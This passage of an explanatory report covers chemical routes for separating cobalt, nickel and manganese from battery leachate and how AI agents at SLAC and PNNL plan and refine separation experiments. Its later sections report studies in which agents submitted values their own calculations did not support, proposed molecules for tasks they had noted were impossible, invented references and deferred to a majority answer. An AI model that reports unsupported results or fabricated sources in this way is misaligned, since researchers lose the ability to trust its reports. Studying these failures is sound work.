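| Manganese | 1.9 × 10⁻¹³ | 8.1 |

Precipitation looks promising on these numbers. At pH 7.1, when cobalt hydroxide begins to form, only 0.01 moles of nickel per litre should remain dissolved. Stopping at that pH would recover 90 percent of the nickel with almost no cobalt. Manganese should stay in solution until about 99 percent of the cobalt has precipitated.

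The metals are hard to separate partly because published solubility products differ. *Fast Method to Determine Solubility Products of Sparingly Soluble Salts* (Guse, Metzger and colleagues, 2024) lists values for nickel hydroxide from 1.07 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 6.03 × 10⁻¹⁶. Depending on which value a chemist uses, the predicted share of nickel that precipitates before the cobalt ranges from 62 to 99 percent.

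A more serious problem is that the calculation assumes each metal forms its own pure crystals. Nickel and cobalt ions have the same charge and similar sizes, and Guse and colleagues explain that such ions can replace one another in a solid. Sulphate from the solution can also replace some of the hydroxide.

Mazur and Penha tested how accurate such predictions are. They dissolved pure salts of lithium, cobalt, nickel and manganese in sulphuric acid, without the copper and aluminium found in real leachate, and used commercial software to predict the effect of adding sodium hydroxide. The software predicted that no solid would form at first, then a solid containing only nickel and cobalt would form, and finally the manganese would precipitate with the remaining nickel and cobalt. Even in theory, the software's results showed no way to precipitate nickel and cobalt separately.

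The experiment separated the metals less well than predicted. At pH 3.1, where no solid was predicted to form, the solution lost 17 percent of its manganese, 7 percent of its nickel and 4.5 percent of its cobalt. A recycler who removes iron and aluminium at a similar pH may also lose some of the target metals. The next step was predicted to remove 93 percent of the nickel, 89 percent of the cobalt and no manganese. It removed 90 percent of the nickel and 77 percent of the cobalt, along with 15 percent of the manganese and 25 percent of the lithium. Cobalt would make up about 46 percent of the combined mass of nickel, cobalt and manganese in that solid, and nickel about 47 percent.

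The lithium in the solid is surprising because its compounds were well below the concentration at which they should form a solid. Mazur and Penha suspect that the hydroxides formed so quickly that they trapped pockets of liquid, and that lithium and sodium ions also stuck to the surface of the disordered solid. In a related experiment, most of the lithium loss happened within five minutes of adding the alkali. Washing the solid three times removed only about a fifth of the lithium and sodium. Ageing it for up to two weeks did not make it noticeably more crystalline.

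Other reagents can separate manganese more cleanly. In *Use of manganese sulfide as a sustainable precipitant*, Ho and Lee (2025) added solid manganese sulphide to battery leachate to remove cobalt and nickel. Cobalt and nickel sulphides are much less soluble than manganese sulphide, so they precipitate while the manganese dissolves. eCampusOntario lists solubility products of 2.3 × 10⁻¹³ for manganese sulphide and 4 × 10⁻²⁰ for one form of nickel sulphide, which is several million times smaller. WebAssign's value for cobalt sulphide is only ten times smaller than this nickel value, so the method does not separate nickel from cobalt.

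### Where the chemicals and salt waste come from

Mazur and Penha needed 3.6 moles of sodium hydroxide per litre of leachate to precipitate all the cobalt, nickel and manganese. Most of it never reacted with a battery metal, because the first 2.8 moles, or 78 percent, went mainly to neutralising leftover acid. If nearly all the sodium ends up as sodium sulphate, each litre produces about 250 grams of this salt and only 23 grams of the three metals.

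Solvent extraction also produces sodium sulphate waste. Each metal ion that moves into the oil releases two hydrogen ions, which the operator has to neutralise to keep the pH steady. Many plants do this in advance by treating the extractant with sodium hydroxide (saponification), but the sodium still ends up in the water. When sulphuric acid is used for stripping, each pass produces about 2.4 kilograms of sodium sulphate per kilogram of cobalt. The second extraction in the worked example would produce this waste again.

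Before extracting any cobalt, Vieceli and colleagues had already dissolved the metals in acid, precipitated them with alkali, and dissolved them in acid again. Acid-based recycling can produce as much as 42 kilograms of carbon dioxide and 6.6 kilograms of wastewater per electric-vehicle cell, according to figures cited by Nogueira and colleagues.

Cobalt can also speed up the oxidation of the oil's diluent into carboxylic acids. According to Vieceli and colleagues, these acids would reverse the preference for cobalt over nickel. Plants add an antioxidant to prevent the oxidation.

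### Why there is so much trial and error

Settings that seem harmless individually can cause problems when combined. Vieceli and colleagues ran 18 experiments varying the pH, the ratio of oil to water and the concentration of extractant. In 17 of them, no more than 18 percent of the nickel moved into the oil. In the other, all three settings were moderately above their middle values, and 53 percent of the nickel moved into the oil. A chemist who started from the middle values and changed one setting at a time would have missed this. The 18 experiments covered only one extractant, one diluent and one feed.

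The diluent also affects extraction. Ahamed and colleagues compared 11 diluents made from petroleum, used cooking oil, plants, recycled plastic or tall oil (a by-product of wood pulping). With DEHPA in a diluent made from recycled plastic, the half-extraction pH of nickel rose to 5.5, from the usual 4.2–4.4. By the formula above, this cuts nickel's D more than a hundredfold at any given pH. Ahamed and colleagues could not explain the differences between diluents by the dielectric constant, the electrical property chemists often use for this, because they expected it to be similar for all 11.

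Design tools can also fail. Locati and colleagues found that a standard graphical method gave the wrong number of counter-current stages when they used saponified extractant. Mazur and Penha think their software missed mixed hydroxides because its database seems to contain only single-metal hydroxides. People or AI agents searching for better chemistry therefore need laboratory results as well as calculations, and they need to repeat experiments because results like the nickel figures at pH 5 are so noisy.

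### Other ways to recycle a battery

Nogueira and colleagues cite a projection that hydrometallurgy, which dissolves the metals, will account for 90 percent of global battery recycling capacity in 2030. The main alternatives avoid some of its problems, but several still leave cobalt and nickel to be separated.

Smelting reduces the metal oxides to metal or simpler oxides in a furnace, often at 800 to 1,000 °C or more. It can handle many kinds of battery, but *An innovative data-driven approach to the design and optimization of battery recycling* (Emami, Gomez-Moreno and colleagues, 2025) reports that metallurgical routes of this kind leave lithium in the slag and lose the graphite, plastics and electrolyte. The resulting alloy still contains both cobalt and nickel. *Separation of Co(II), Mn(II) and Ni(II)* (Jeon, Wen and Lee) describes dissolving such an alloy in sulphuric acid, after which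 the recycler still has to separate the metals.

**Direct recycling** keeps the cathode powder intact and repairs it for use in new batteries. Emami and colleagues simulated a process that separates cathode powder from graphite by froth flotation, in which air bubbles carry one kind of particle to the surface. They tried 10,000 random combinations of settings for each design and then optimised the last design. The best compromise recovered 66.3 percent of the NMC powder at 95.7 percent purity. The simulated feed contained only NMC111, so a real mixture of cathodes would probably be harder to process. Direct recycling also reproduces the old cathode formula, which is less useful if manufacturers have moved to one with more nickel.

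A recycler who wants to make new NMC cathodes does not need to separate the three metals completely. Mazur and Penha precipitated them all at once and recovered more than 99.7 percent of each as a mixed hydroxide, similar to the material manufacturers use to make cathodes. A recycler would still have to remove the sodium and lithium from it, and add fresh metal to change the ratio of the three metals.

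In *Toward Sustainable Lithium Recovery*, Wang, Hou and colleagues extracted lithium first by heating cathode powder under pressure with water and an organic acid. They extracted over 99 percent of the lithium from NMC, with less than 1 percent of the other metals, and 94 percent of the lithium from commercial black mass. They estimate that the process would increase revenue by over 40 percent and cut greenhouse gas emissions by up to 39 percent compared with conventional acid recycling. The nickel, cobalt and manganese stay behind as mixed oxides, so this process also postpones their separation.

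*Selective separation and recovery of Co(II) and Ni(II) from lithium-ion battery*, by Xiao, Yan and Gao, describes a plastic membrane containing Cyanex 272, which avoids mixing large volumes of oil and water. The membrane achieved a separation factor of 209.5 at pH 6.8 and 75 °C and kept about 98 percent of its capacity after 20 cycles. But it held only 1.42 milligrams of metal per gram, so a plant would need about 700 kilograms of membrane to capture one kilogram of cobalt per cycle.

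**Deep eutectic solvents** are mixtures that melt at a much lower temperature than their ingredients do separately. They can dissolve metal oxides, and chemists can adjust their composition to change how strongly they hold each metal. *Hydration Equilibrium-controlled Cation-Anion Coordination Competition for Precise Recovery of All Valuable Metals* (Cheng, Ru and colleagues, 2025) describes separating nickel, cobalt, manganese and lithium by controlling only the temperature and the amount of water in the solvent, without a separate extractant or precipitant. It reports yields above 94 percent and purities above 97 percent. The team regenerated the solvent by evaporating the water and topping up the ingredients, and ran the process in a 10-litre unit.

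Ten litres is a small test for a process that has to evaporate water every time it reuses the solvent, though Cheng and colleagues take the result as proof that the process is feasible in industry. Their results still set a demanding standard for new chemistry. They achieved purity well above the SLAC team's target of 80 percent, so a new method that only just met that target would need some other advantage, such as lower cost, less waste or the ability to handle dirtier batteries.

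## How would a team of AI agents choose and refine the experiments?

At SLAC, the agents will suggest experiments and people will decide which ones to run. The team has not published how the agents will choose what to suggest, but most systems of this kind follow a similar loop, and research from 2025 and 2026 shows where it tends to go wrong.

### What the team has described

Some agents will search papers and datasets while others develop hypotheses, GovCIO Media & Research reported, and the researchers will feed results back to the agents. People will run the tests, according to the later interview, although Anderson lists "testing new approaches" among the agents' tasks.

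Maniyanganam said the researchers will do only a limited number of experiments, rather than the "thousands" in their original approach, "because other experiments were done by the AI agent". He probably means that the agents will rule out unpromising experiments by prediction or calculation, since no one has mentioned a robotic laboratory. Some other Genesis projects do have one, such as Berkeley Lab's, which plans to connect a team of agents to its robotic A-Lab. If SLAC's agents wrongly rule out a good route, nobody will find out unless the researchers also test a few of the rejected routes.

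The steps below come from published systems and are not SLAC's disclosed design.

### Finding and reading documents

A language model learns a lot of chemistry in training, but it can't reliably recall a particular number or its source. Most systems therefore begin by retrieving documents. Software splits papers into short passages and converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the agent's question in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the model's input. *Agentic workflow enables the recovery of critical materials from complex feedstocks* (Ritchhart, Allec and colleagues, 2026) describes how CICERO, a system that recovers metals by selective precipitation, retrieves passages this way.

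How accurately a model extracts data from the documents depends on their format and age. *Thermodynamic Prediction Enabled by Automatic Dataset Building and Machine Learning* (2025) describes a language model extracting stability constants, which measure how strongly a metal ion binds to another molecule or ion, from a database. A check of 50 values found virtually no mistakes. In the same project, the success rate for extracting thermodynamic data on minerals from papers was 84.2 percent for those published after 2000 and 43.8 percent for older ones. This could be a problem for SLAC's agents, because much of the basic work on solvent extraction was published before 2000.

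Models also invent references. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) cites an early study in which 55 percent of GPT-3.5's references and 18 percent of GPT-4's did not exist. Giving models a search engine helps but does not solve the problem. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) concludes that 3 to 13 percent of the web addresses cited by ten models and agents had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7 percent for two "deep research" agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, and 4.8 percent for models that searched once. Most of that gap came from one Google agent.

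Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool for checking links, and the share of broken links fell below 1 percent. These models are all at least a generation old, so current ones may do better. The tool can show that a page exists but not that the page supports the claim. *AskChem* (2026) describes a chemistry database that stores each claim with a link to the paper and a word-for-word quotation, though it warns that the extracted claims can still be wrong. A quotation would help a SLAC researcher see quickly whether the work in a paper used acidic battery leachate or something much easier to work with.

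### From a question to a ranked list of routes

The next step is to turn the documents into proposals. In an early system, *MOOSE-Chem* (2024), agents search the chemistry literature for "inspirations", ideas from outside the immediate problem that might help with it. They combine each one with the research question to form a hypothesis. By default they do this up to three times, because chemists seldom need more than three inspirations for one idea.

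A useful proposal for battery waste would specify a reagent, a range of acidity and an order of steps, and explain why the metals will separate. Without that explanation, a failed test rules out one set of conditions but gives little guidance on what to try next.

Other agents then criticise and rank the proposals. In Google's Co-Scientist, which Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, describe, a Reflection agent reviews each hypothesis. A Ranking agent compares them in pairs, partly through simulated debates, and an Evolution agent rewrites the promising ones. The results of the comparisons set an Elo rating, the kind of score used in chess. In the standard chess formula, player A's expected score against player B is

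1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating)/400))

so a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning about 64 percent of the time. Here, though, a language model judges the games. A high rating means that the judge liked a hypothesis, and as Gottweis and colleagues point out, the rating does not rest on independent evidence that the hypothesis is true.

They also found that giving the Reflection agent a search tool prevented hypotheses that looked new but were implausible. An agent that critiques proposals seems to need its own way to look up facts, because otherwise it can only judge whether a proposal sounds right.

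Oncologists picked five drugs to test from Co-Scientist's 30 top-ranked candidates for treating a form of leukaemia, and three of the five inhibited the cancer cells. It is hard to say how much of this success was due to the ranking and how much to the oncologists. SLAC will have the same difficulty if its chemists pick a few experiments from a long list.

### From a route to test conditions

To test a route such as "extract the cobalt with a phosphinic acid", an agent or a researcher first has to turn it into a table of settings for the pH, the extractant concentration, the ratio of oil to water, the temperature and the mixing time. The table should include repeats, and controls that leave out the supposed cause of the separation.

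Language models can draft such tables, but someone has to check them. Ritchhart and colleagues had to correct CICERO's maximum concentration for one reagent, sodium oxalate, presumably because the salt doesn't dissolve well enough.

After the test, the researchers measure how much of each metal is in each layer or solid. Ordinary software can calculate purity and yield from these measurements, so a language model does not need to do the arithmetic.

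The planned measurements may miss some useful information, such as a solid film that a chemist sees forming between the oil and the water. SLAC's agents can use such unexpected observations only if the researchers write them down. *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* (2026) describes SynAgent, a system that can write its own analysis tools. In one series of experiments, it identified and measured an unplanned feature in electron-microscope images.

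### Choosing the next experiment with Bayesian optimization

Bayesian optimization is a common way to choose the next settings once there are some results, though SLAC has not said whether it will use this method. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, to the results so far. For any untested settings, the model gives a predicted result, μ, and an uncertainty, σ. The uncertainty is small near tested settings and larger further away.

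A second formula then scores each possible experiment. One popular choice is expected improvement, the average amount by which an experiment would beat the best result so far, counting any result that fails to beat it as zero:

EI = (μ − b) × Φ(z) + σ × φ(z), where z = (μ − b) / σ

Here b is the best result so far. Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from a standard bell curve falls below z, and φ(z) is the height of the curve at z. The formula gives a high score to experiments with a good prediction, a large uncertainty or both.

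In a made-up example, the purest cobalt so far is 72 percent pure, and the team can run only one more experiment. Experiment A makes a small change to the best run, while experiment B uses conditions far from any the team has tried.

| | A: safe | B: uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted purity (μ) | 74% | 70% |
| Uncertainty (σ) | 1 point | 8 points |
| z | 2 | −0.25 |
| Chance of beating 72% | 98% | 40% |
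| Expected improvement | 2.0 points | 2.3 points |
| Chance of reaching 80% | About one in a billion | 11% |

The expected improvements work out as follows:

- A: 2 × 0.977 + 1 × 0.054 = 2.0
- B: −2 × 0.401 + 8 × 0.387 = 2.3

The method picks B, even though B will probably be worse than the current best. A is almost certain to help, but only by about two points. B could help a lot, and only B has a real chance of reaching the project's target of 80 percent.

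The choice is sensitive to the assumptions. If B's uncertainty were 6 points instead of 8, its expected improvement would drop to 1.5 and the method would pick A. When a model is fitted to only a handful of results, its uncertainty estimate can easily be off by that much.

Yield can also change the choice between A and B. A common way to account for it is to multiply the expected improvement by the chance that the yield will be acceptable. If that chance is 90 percent for A and 60 percent for B, the scores become 1.8 and 1.4, which favors A. SLAC has published no yield target, so the team would have to set the minimum acceptable yield itself.

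Another difficulty is that identical runs can give quite different amounts of nickel, as they did for Vieceli and colleagues, so the best result so far may just be luck. The statistical model can allow for this noise if the researchers repeat some experiments.

Bayesian optimization can only search the options it is given. It can find the best pH for a known extractant, but it will not suggest a reagent that isn't on its list. Language-model agents can propose new reagents and mechanisms, which is why *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents* presents SynAgent as a complement to Bayesian optimization rather than a replacement.

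Agents seem to be fairly poor at choosing experimental conditions by themselves. In *Crucible*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models as chemistry agents. In one set of tasks, an agent had to find the best conditions for a reaction using a limited number of experiments, and the researchers supplied the results from published data. A score of 0 meant the agent did no better than choosing at random, and 1 meant it found the best conditions available. The highest score was 0.464, from a model that came twelfth overall.

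The three best models overall did worse partly because of their prior knowledge. For one type of reaction, they started with two well-known catalyst ingredients and rarely tried a third, triphenylphosphine, which gave the highest average yield in most of the tasks. SLAC's agents could similarly keep choosing Cyanex 272 because so much of the cobalt literature is about it. The 14 models did not include the flagship models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which might have done better.

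### Revising the explanation

A result should change the agents' explanation as well as the settings they try next. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a system in which agents record each hypothesis with a confidence between 0 and 1 and update it as evidence comes in. One hypothesis started at 0.50 and fell to 0.14. If these numbers were true probabilities, the evidence would have been about six times as likely if the hypothesis was false as if it was true. Such a record lets a researcher see which experiment changed the agents' course. Keeping it properly takes a capable model. An older model, GPT-4.1, barely developed its hypotheses.

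Language-model agents tend to trust their prior knowledge too much and stick with early successes, according to *Hypothesis-Driven Autonomous Materials Synthesis with Multimodal LLM Agents*. SynAgent tries to counter this by running experiments designed to disprove its own hypothesis.

For example, suppose an agent claims that a new extractant prefers cobalt because cobalt switches from six neighbouring atoms to four. The colour of the oil would be an easy test of this proposed "chemical driver", because cobalt is usually pink with six neighbours and deep blue with four. If the oil turns pink, the explanation is probably wrong, even if the cobalt is very pure.

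### One agent or several?

Dividing the work lets several agents search different fields at once, each with a shorter and more focused input, and lets a separate critic check the results without being biased by an earlier answer of its own. The evidence on whether this helps is mixed. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 configurations, all with the same tools, instructions and computing power. On a financial analysis task that splits easily into parts, a centrally coordinated team did 80.8 percent better than one agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 percent worse than one agent.

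In SLAC's project, a literature search splits easily among agents, with one reading about proteins and another about ores. Designing a recycling process is more sequential, because the acid and salt left over from one step affect the next. It may therefore be better to use several agents for the search and one for the process design. None of the six benchmarks that Kim and colleagues used was about chemistry, so their results are only a rough guide here.

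Mistakes can also pass from one agent to the next. If a literature agent misreads an extractant's half-extraction pH by one unit, the formula for these extractants gives a distribution ratio that is wrong by a factor of 100. The agent that designs the process will use the wrong number, and a critic that sees only the finished proposal may find it consistent. In Kim and colleagues' tests, errors grew 17.2-fold when agents worked independently with no one checking their output, but only 4.4-fold when a central agent checked it.

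Another risk is that the agents simply agree with one another. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, had ten copies of the same model discuss difficult questions. In the worst case, agents adopted the majority's answer 85.5 percent of the time, and teams sometimes voted down a correct answer that one agent had found. The discussions used 2.1 to 3.4 times as much text as having each agent recheck its own work, and were no more accurate. These were small models without assigned roles, so a team of specialised agents built on a stronger model may do better.

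Telling agents to value accuracy over agreement may not be enough. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) reports that such an instruction did not reduce how often agents switched from a right answer to a wrong one. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) describes how judge agents, too, may echo a confident answer that contains serious errors. SLAC could have each agent answer before seeing the others' answers, and let the critic look up the original data.

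The software around the models also matters in a nine-month project. *Autonomous heterogeneous catalyst discovery with a self-evolving multi-agent digital twin* (2026), which presents a system of eight agents and 27 tools, lists three common failures of long-running agents: drifting from the original context, passing data in the wrong format, and stopping too early. It attributes these failures more to the surrounding software than to the models.

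### Why look in biochemistry and geology?

Cobalt and nickel behave alike with most of the reagents recyclers use, but they often behave differently in living things and minerals. Steve Eglash, who directs SLAC's Applied Energy Division, told GovCIO Media & Research that the agents' ability to look across disciplines "strikes me as very powerful". The following two examples come from outside the SLAC team.

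The gut bacterium *E. coli* makes a protein called NikR, which switches off the cell's nickel intake when there is enough nickel inside. NikR holds the nickel ion with four atoms arranged in a flat square. This shape suits nickel better than cobalt, a difference that a chemist could exploit.

Several things would have to be true for NikR to work in leachate:

- **It would have to bind nickel in acid.** Three of the four atoms belong to histidine, a building block of proteins that typically picks up a hydrogen ion below about pH 6 and then can't bind a metal. Leachate is usually far more acidic than that.
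- **It would have to keep its shape** in a concentrated salt solution.
- **The leachate would have to be free of copper,** which binds to the protein more tightly than nickel does.
- **It would have to survive many uses.** Each unit of the protein weighs about 250 times as much as the nickel ion it holds, so capturing a kilogram of nickel would take about 250 kilograms of protein per cycle.

The protein itself therefore looks like a poor choice. A more realistic idea is to copy the flat square in a small, sturdy molecule that binds through atoms less sensitive to acid. HARVEST-CMM, the UC Santa Barbara project, is designing both proteins and small metal-binding molecules.

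**A mineral that collects cobalt.** Seawater contains hundreds of times more nickel than cobalt, yet some of the manganese-rich crusts on the sea floor contain about as much cobalt as nickel. The usual explanation is that manganese oxide takes an electron from the cobalt, and the resulting 3+ ion stays in the solid. Nickel is much harder to oxidise and remains 2+. In simplified form, the reaction is:

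MnO₂ + 2 Co²⁺ + 2 H₂O → Mn²⁺ + 2 CoOOH + 2 H⁺

A recycler might use this reaction to separate cobalt from nickel in solution. But the reaction produces hydrogen ions, so a strongly acidic solution would push it backwards, and the recycler would have to neutralise much of the acid first. The recycler would also have to remove any leftover peroxide, because it dissolves manganese oxide in acid. The solid would have to take up little nickel by other means, such as on its surface, and the reaction would have to be much faster than it is on the sea floor.

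If all this worked, the recycler would have a solid containing cobalt and manganese. Separating those two, for instance with DEHPA, is easier than separating cobalt from nickel.

Mineral-like materials already separate other metals. Slides from ORNL, a national laboratory in Tennessee, describe a layered aluminium hydroxide that takes up lithium more readily than sodium or potassium. SLAC's partner USC also has geological expertise. Raffio describes another Genesis project there, led by Karen Lloyd, on how rocks, underground water and microbes concentrate critical minerals. No one has announced a link between the two projects.

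Both examples sound plausible only if one ignores the acidity. Agents that search widely will probably find many ideas like these, so they will need a critic that compares the conditions in the paper each idea came from with those in the leachate.

### What atomic-scale calculation could add

Frank Abild-Pedersen, one of the project's investigators, simulates reactions at surfaces. His part in the battery work is not public, but he could plausibly calculate how strongly a proposed molecule or surface binds each metal. The agents could then discard poor candidates before anyone buys chemicals. The calculations might also show why a molecule binds one metal more strongly than others.

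In the simplest case, the difference between two metals' binding energies, ΔΔG, sets the separation factor:

separation factor = e^(ΔΔG / RT)

R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 25 °C, RT is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole, so each additional difference of 5.7 kilojoules per mole multiplies the separation factor by ten. Cyanex 272's factor of about 2,500 for cobalt over nickel corresponds to a difference of 19 kilojoules per mole, while DEHPA's factor of 3 corresponds to a difference of less than 3 kilojoules per mole.

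Chemists conventionally call a calculation accurate if it is within one kilocalorie, or 4.2 kilojoules, per mole. An error of that size changes the separation factor about fivefold. With this accuracy, researchers could distinguish Cyanex 272 from DEHPA, but they could not reliably distinguish a separation factor of 3 from no separation. The calculation would be most useful for finding large differences, and researchers would have to measure the small ones.

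Some of the error may cancel when chemists compare similar metals. *Computationally Guided and Experimentally Validated Design of Custom Chelators* describes a method that relies on this cancellation to predict how strongly molecules bind metals, and checks it against experiments. Simulations can also predict reaction rates. Sagresti, Benedetti and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating metal complex formation and dynamics in aqueous solutions*, calculated how stable cadmium complexes are in water and how fast they form and break up. Nickel generally exchanges the molecules bound to it more slowly than cobalt does, so a short contact time with a slow-acting reagent might favour cobalt.

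Abild-Pedersen would still need to watch how agents set up the calculations. Cobalt, nickel and manganese ions have unpaired electrons, and whoever runs a calculation has to specify how many. Liu and colleagues warn that a calculation with the wrong number can finish normally and give a believable energy.

### Wrong constants and unsupported numbers

*El Agente Gráfico* (2026) reports a test in which GPT-5, a 2025 model, miscalculated an acid's pKa using only web search and the ability to run code. pKa measures how readily an acid gives up a hydrogen ion. The agent's answer was −5.0, while the accepted range was −2.70 to 1.50. Each unit is a factor of ten, so the acid came out at least 200 times too strong. This was a single run, but a similar mistake would matter in battery recycling because an extractant's pKa helps determine the pH at which it picks up each metal.

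Liu and colleagues found that agents also report numbers their calculations do not support. One agent planned eight calculations, but the software rejected four for exceeding the computing limit. The agent wrote that the rest were "not enough" for its method, but it estimated the missing value anyway and submitted an energy twice the correct one.

The models were also too optimistic about reaction yields. One predicted 80 percent for a reaction that gave 0.5 percent. For reactions with yields below 20 percent, only one of 140 predictions was within 10 percentage points, and every model's average prediction was too high. This may be because chemists mostly publish reactions that work. The result is worrying for a project that hopes to replace most of its experiments with predictions, although SLAC's agents will predict separations, which Liu and colleagues did not test.

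Specialised chemistry tools more than doubled the score of the best model in their study, from 0.239 to 0.545 out of 1. But *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) argues that agents with tools still make mistakes, though of different kinds. An agent can choose the wrong tool, misread a correct result or combine valid steps in an order that makes no chemical sense.

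One remedy is to have the language model plan the work and specialised models make every scientific prediction, as in *Autocata* (2026), a system for finding catalysts. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) gives a reason to do this. When two general-purpose agents extracted reactions from chemistry papers, the agents had written more than 70 percent of the wrong molecules themselves instead of copying them from a tool's output.

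Another remedy is to write down how an expert would proceed. *Can Autonomous LLM Agents Execute Multireference Quantum Chemistry Calculations?* (2026) describes giving an agent a "decision ladder", a structured set of rules for difficult calculations. With these rules, the agent could calculate 44.1 percent of 558 reference values, up from 24.9 percent, and its average error fell slightly. For SLAC, such rules might require an agent to check the pH, the solubility of each reagent and the effect of leftover copper before it proposes a route.

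Rules only help if the agents follow them. In Liu and colleagues' study, one agent used a tool that showed its preferred molecule had the wrong formula, but still ranked the molecule first. The study also included seven impossible design tasks, for which the right response was to submit nothing. The agents submitted a molecule in 90 of 98 attempts at these tasks, sometimes after writing that a requirement "cannot be satisfied". If SLAC's agents behave the same way, they will propose a list of routes in every cycle, even when none is likely to work, and the researchers will have to reject the bad ones.

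## What have similar AI systems achieved in the laboratory?

AI agents have planned separations that recovered magnesium and rare-earth metals at over 99 percent purity, but no one seems to have published a case of agents separating cobalt from nickel. The closest precedent for SLAC's project is CICERO, a system at another DOE laboratory, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL). Other teams have applied machine learning to battery recycling or used agents to design new battery materials.

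### How CICERO works

CICERO takes a solution of mixed metals and develops a recipe for precipitating a valuable one. PNNL built it on SciLink, its own platform of language-model agents for research. As Ritchhart and colleagues describe it, the process has six steps:

1. **Diagnose.** Researchers measure which elements are in the solution and how much there is of each.
2. **Evaluate.** An agent picks the metal most worth recovering, based on its price, concentration, supply risk and likely purity.
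3. **Hypothesize.** The agent proposes one or more ways to precipitate that metal.
4. **Experiment.** The agent turns the proposal into a batch of 96 experiments and writes the code for a robot, which dispenses the liquids into a plastic plate with 96 small wells.
5. **Process the results.** Software works out the composition of each solid from the instrument's measurements.
6. **Refine.** The agents or the researchers decide whether the separation is good enough and, if it isn't, plan another batch.

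SciLink provides three agents for this work. The Planning Agent searches the literature, makes the proposals and writes the robot's code. The Bayesian Optimization Agent recommends the next conditions. It also examines graphs of how well its statistical model fits the results, and can switch from exploring unfamiliar conditions to refining good ones. The Scalarizer Agent can write software for step 5, but the team already had a script for that, so only the other two agents contributed to the results.

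All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 Google model that is several generations old as of December 2026. Ritchhart and colleagues designed SciLink to work with other models and expect newer ones to improve it. A better model might choose better experiments, but it would not make the solids form or the instruments run faster.

The optimization agent saves its data and past decisions to files, so researchers can shut it down, spend a week in the laboratory and restart it where it left off. This would suit SLAC, where people will carry out the experiments.

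### What the people did

People did the routine work of carrying the plates from the robot to a centrifuge, which spins the solids to the bottom of the wells, and then to the mass spectrometer that measures the metals. They also stepped in where judgement mattered, to adjust the maximum reagent concentrations, fix small bugs in the robot's code and set the purity target for later rounds.

Most of the corrections that Ritchhart and colleagues list are minor. They told the agent where the robot's trash bin was, and to avoid volumes below 5 microlitres and add each reagent to the whole plate before starting on the next. Evidently, an agent with extensive chemistry knowledge can still miss practical details that are obvious to someone standing next to the robot.

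The researchers had much more influence through their prompts, the written instructions they gave the agents. They asked for a simple process "like precipitation" that used only common industrial chemicals. The agent therefore never had to choose between precipitation and solvent extraction, as SLAC's agents may have to.

The agents also deserve only part of the credit for the strategy. Ritchhart and colleagues write in their conclusion that the agent found better value in separating two rare-earth metals from each other than in removing more impurities. But in the published prompt, the researchers had asked it to plan a further purification of neodymium, one of the two metals.

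### CICERO's results

The team tested CICERO on salty water from oil and gas wells in Oklahoma and on two kinds of permanent magnet dissolved in sulphuric acid. The purities in the table are calculated by moles, counting only the metals in the product.

| Source | Target | Reagents | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oilfield water | Magnesium | Sodium hydroxide | 99.4% purity, 86% yield |
| Samarium-cobalt magnets | Samarium | Sodium bicarbonate and sodium hydroxide | 85.0% purity in round one, higher in round two |
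| Neodymium-iron-boron magnets | Neodymium and praseodymium together | Sodium oxalate | Over 99% purity, 93% yield |
| The same magnets, round two | Neodymium apart from praseodymium | Sodium oxalate, with acid or alkali | Separation factor of up to 1.35 |

The oilfield water contained 1,840 parts per million of magnesium and over 13,000 of calcium. The agent chose to target magnesium because it was so abundant, although copper is worth more per atom. It proposed adding sodium hydroxide to precipitate the magnesium and leave the calcium dissolved.

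This separation was fairly easy. Standard tables list a solubility product for calcium hydroxide roughly a million times that of magnesium hydroxide, while those of cobalt and nickel hydroxide differ by a factor of about ten. Even so, too much sodium hydroxide made the product impure, and at the highest doses the solid was 56.5 percent calcium and only 41.4 percent magnesium.

The best run used 3.4 equivalents of sodium hydroxide, but Ritchhart and colleagues also write that the agent chose a range of 1.5 to 2 moles per mole of magnesium. They do not explain the difference, so it is unclear whether the agent's original plan included the best conditions.

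The agent also planned only eight different conditions, with 12 copies of each, although its instructions were to prefer new conditions over repeats. The copies were useful because they showed that the measured concentrations typically varied by 4.0 to 7.6 percent between identical runs, and that two of the 96 samples were outliers.

The team then repeated the separation with 20 millilitres of oilfield water and got a solid in which magnesium made up 98.68 percent of the metal. They describe this as a thousandfold increase in volume, but the mixture came to 29 millilitres, only about 80 times the 360-microlitre limit they had set for each well, so the real increase was probably closer to a hundredfold. The solid weighed about 0.11 grams, while the magnesium in the water could have formed only about 0.09 grams of pure hydroxide, so the solid probably still contained some water. The purity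 figure does not reflect this because it covers only metals.

Samarium made up 21.9 percent of the metal in the first magnet solution, and nearly all the rest was cobalt. The agent proposed precipitating the samarium with bicarbonate and adjusting the acidity with sodium hydroxide to keep the cobalt dissolved. The best product in the first batch of 96 was 85.0 percent samarium, with a separation factor of 22.8.

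This factor is not comparable with those for solvent extraction, because Ritchhart and colleagues compare the solid with the original solution, while the usual definition for solvent extraction compares the two layers after the separation. If 99 percent of the samarium and 5 percent of the cobalt precipitate, the factor is about 20 by their definition and about 1,900 by the usual one.

For the second batch, the optimization agent used the first results to pick a narrower range of conditions. The 85th percentile of purity, the level that the best 15 percent of runs reached or exceeded, rose from about 40 percent to 89 percent. Yields were between 92 and over 99 percent. The rise in purity overstates the improvement because the first batch deliberately included conditions that were unlikely to work. The best purity rose much less, from 85.0 percent to at least 89 percent. According to Ritchhart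 and colleagues, the new results were a few percentage points better than those of published precipitation methods.

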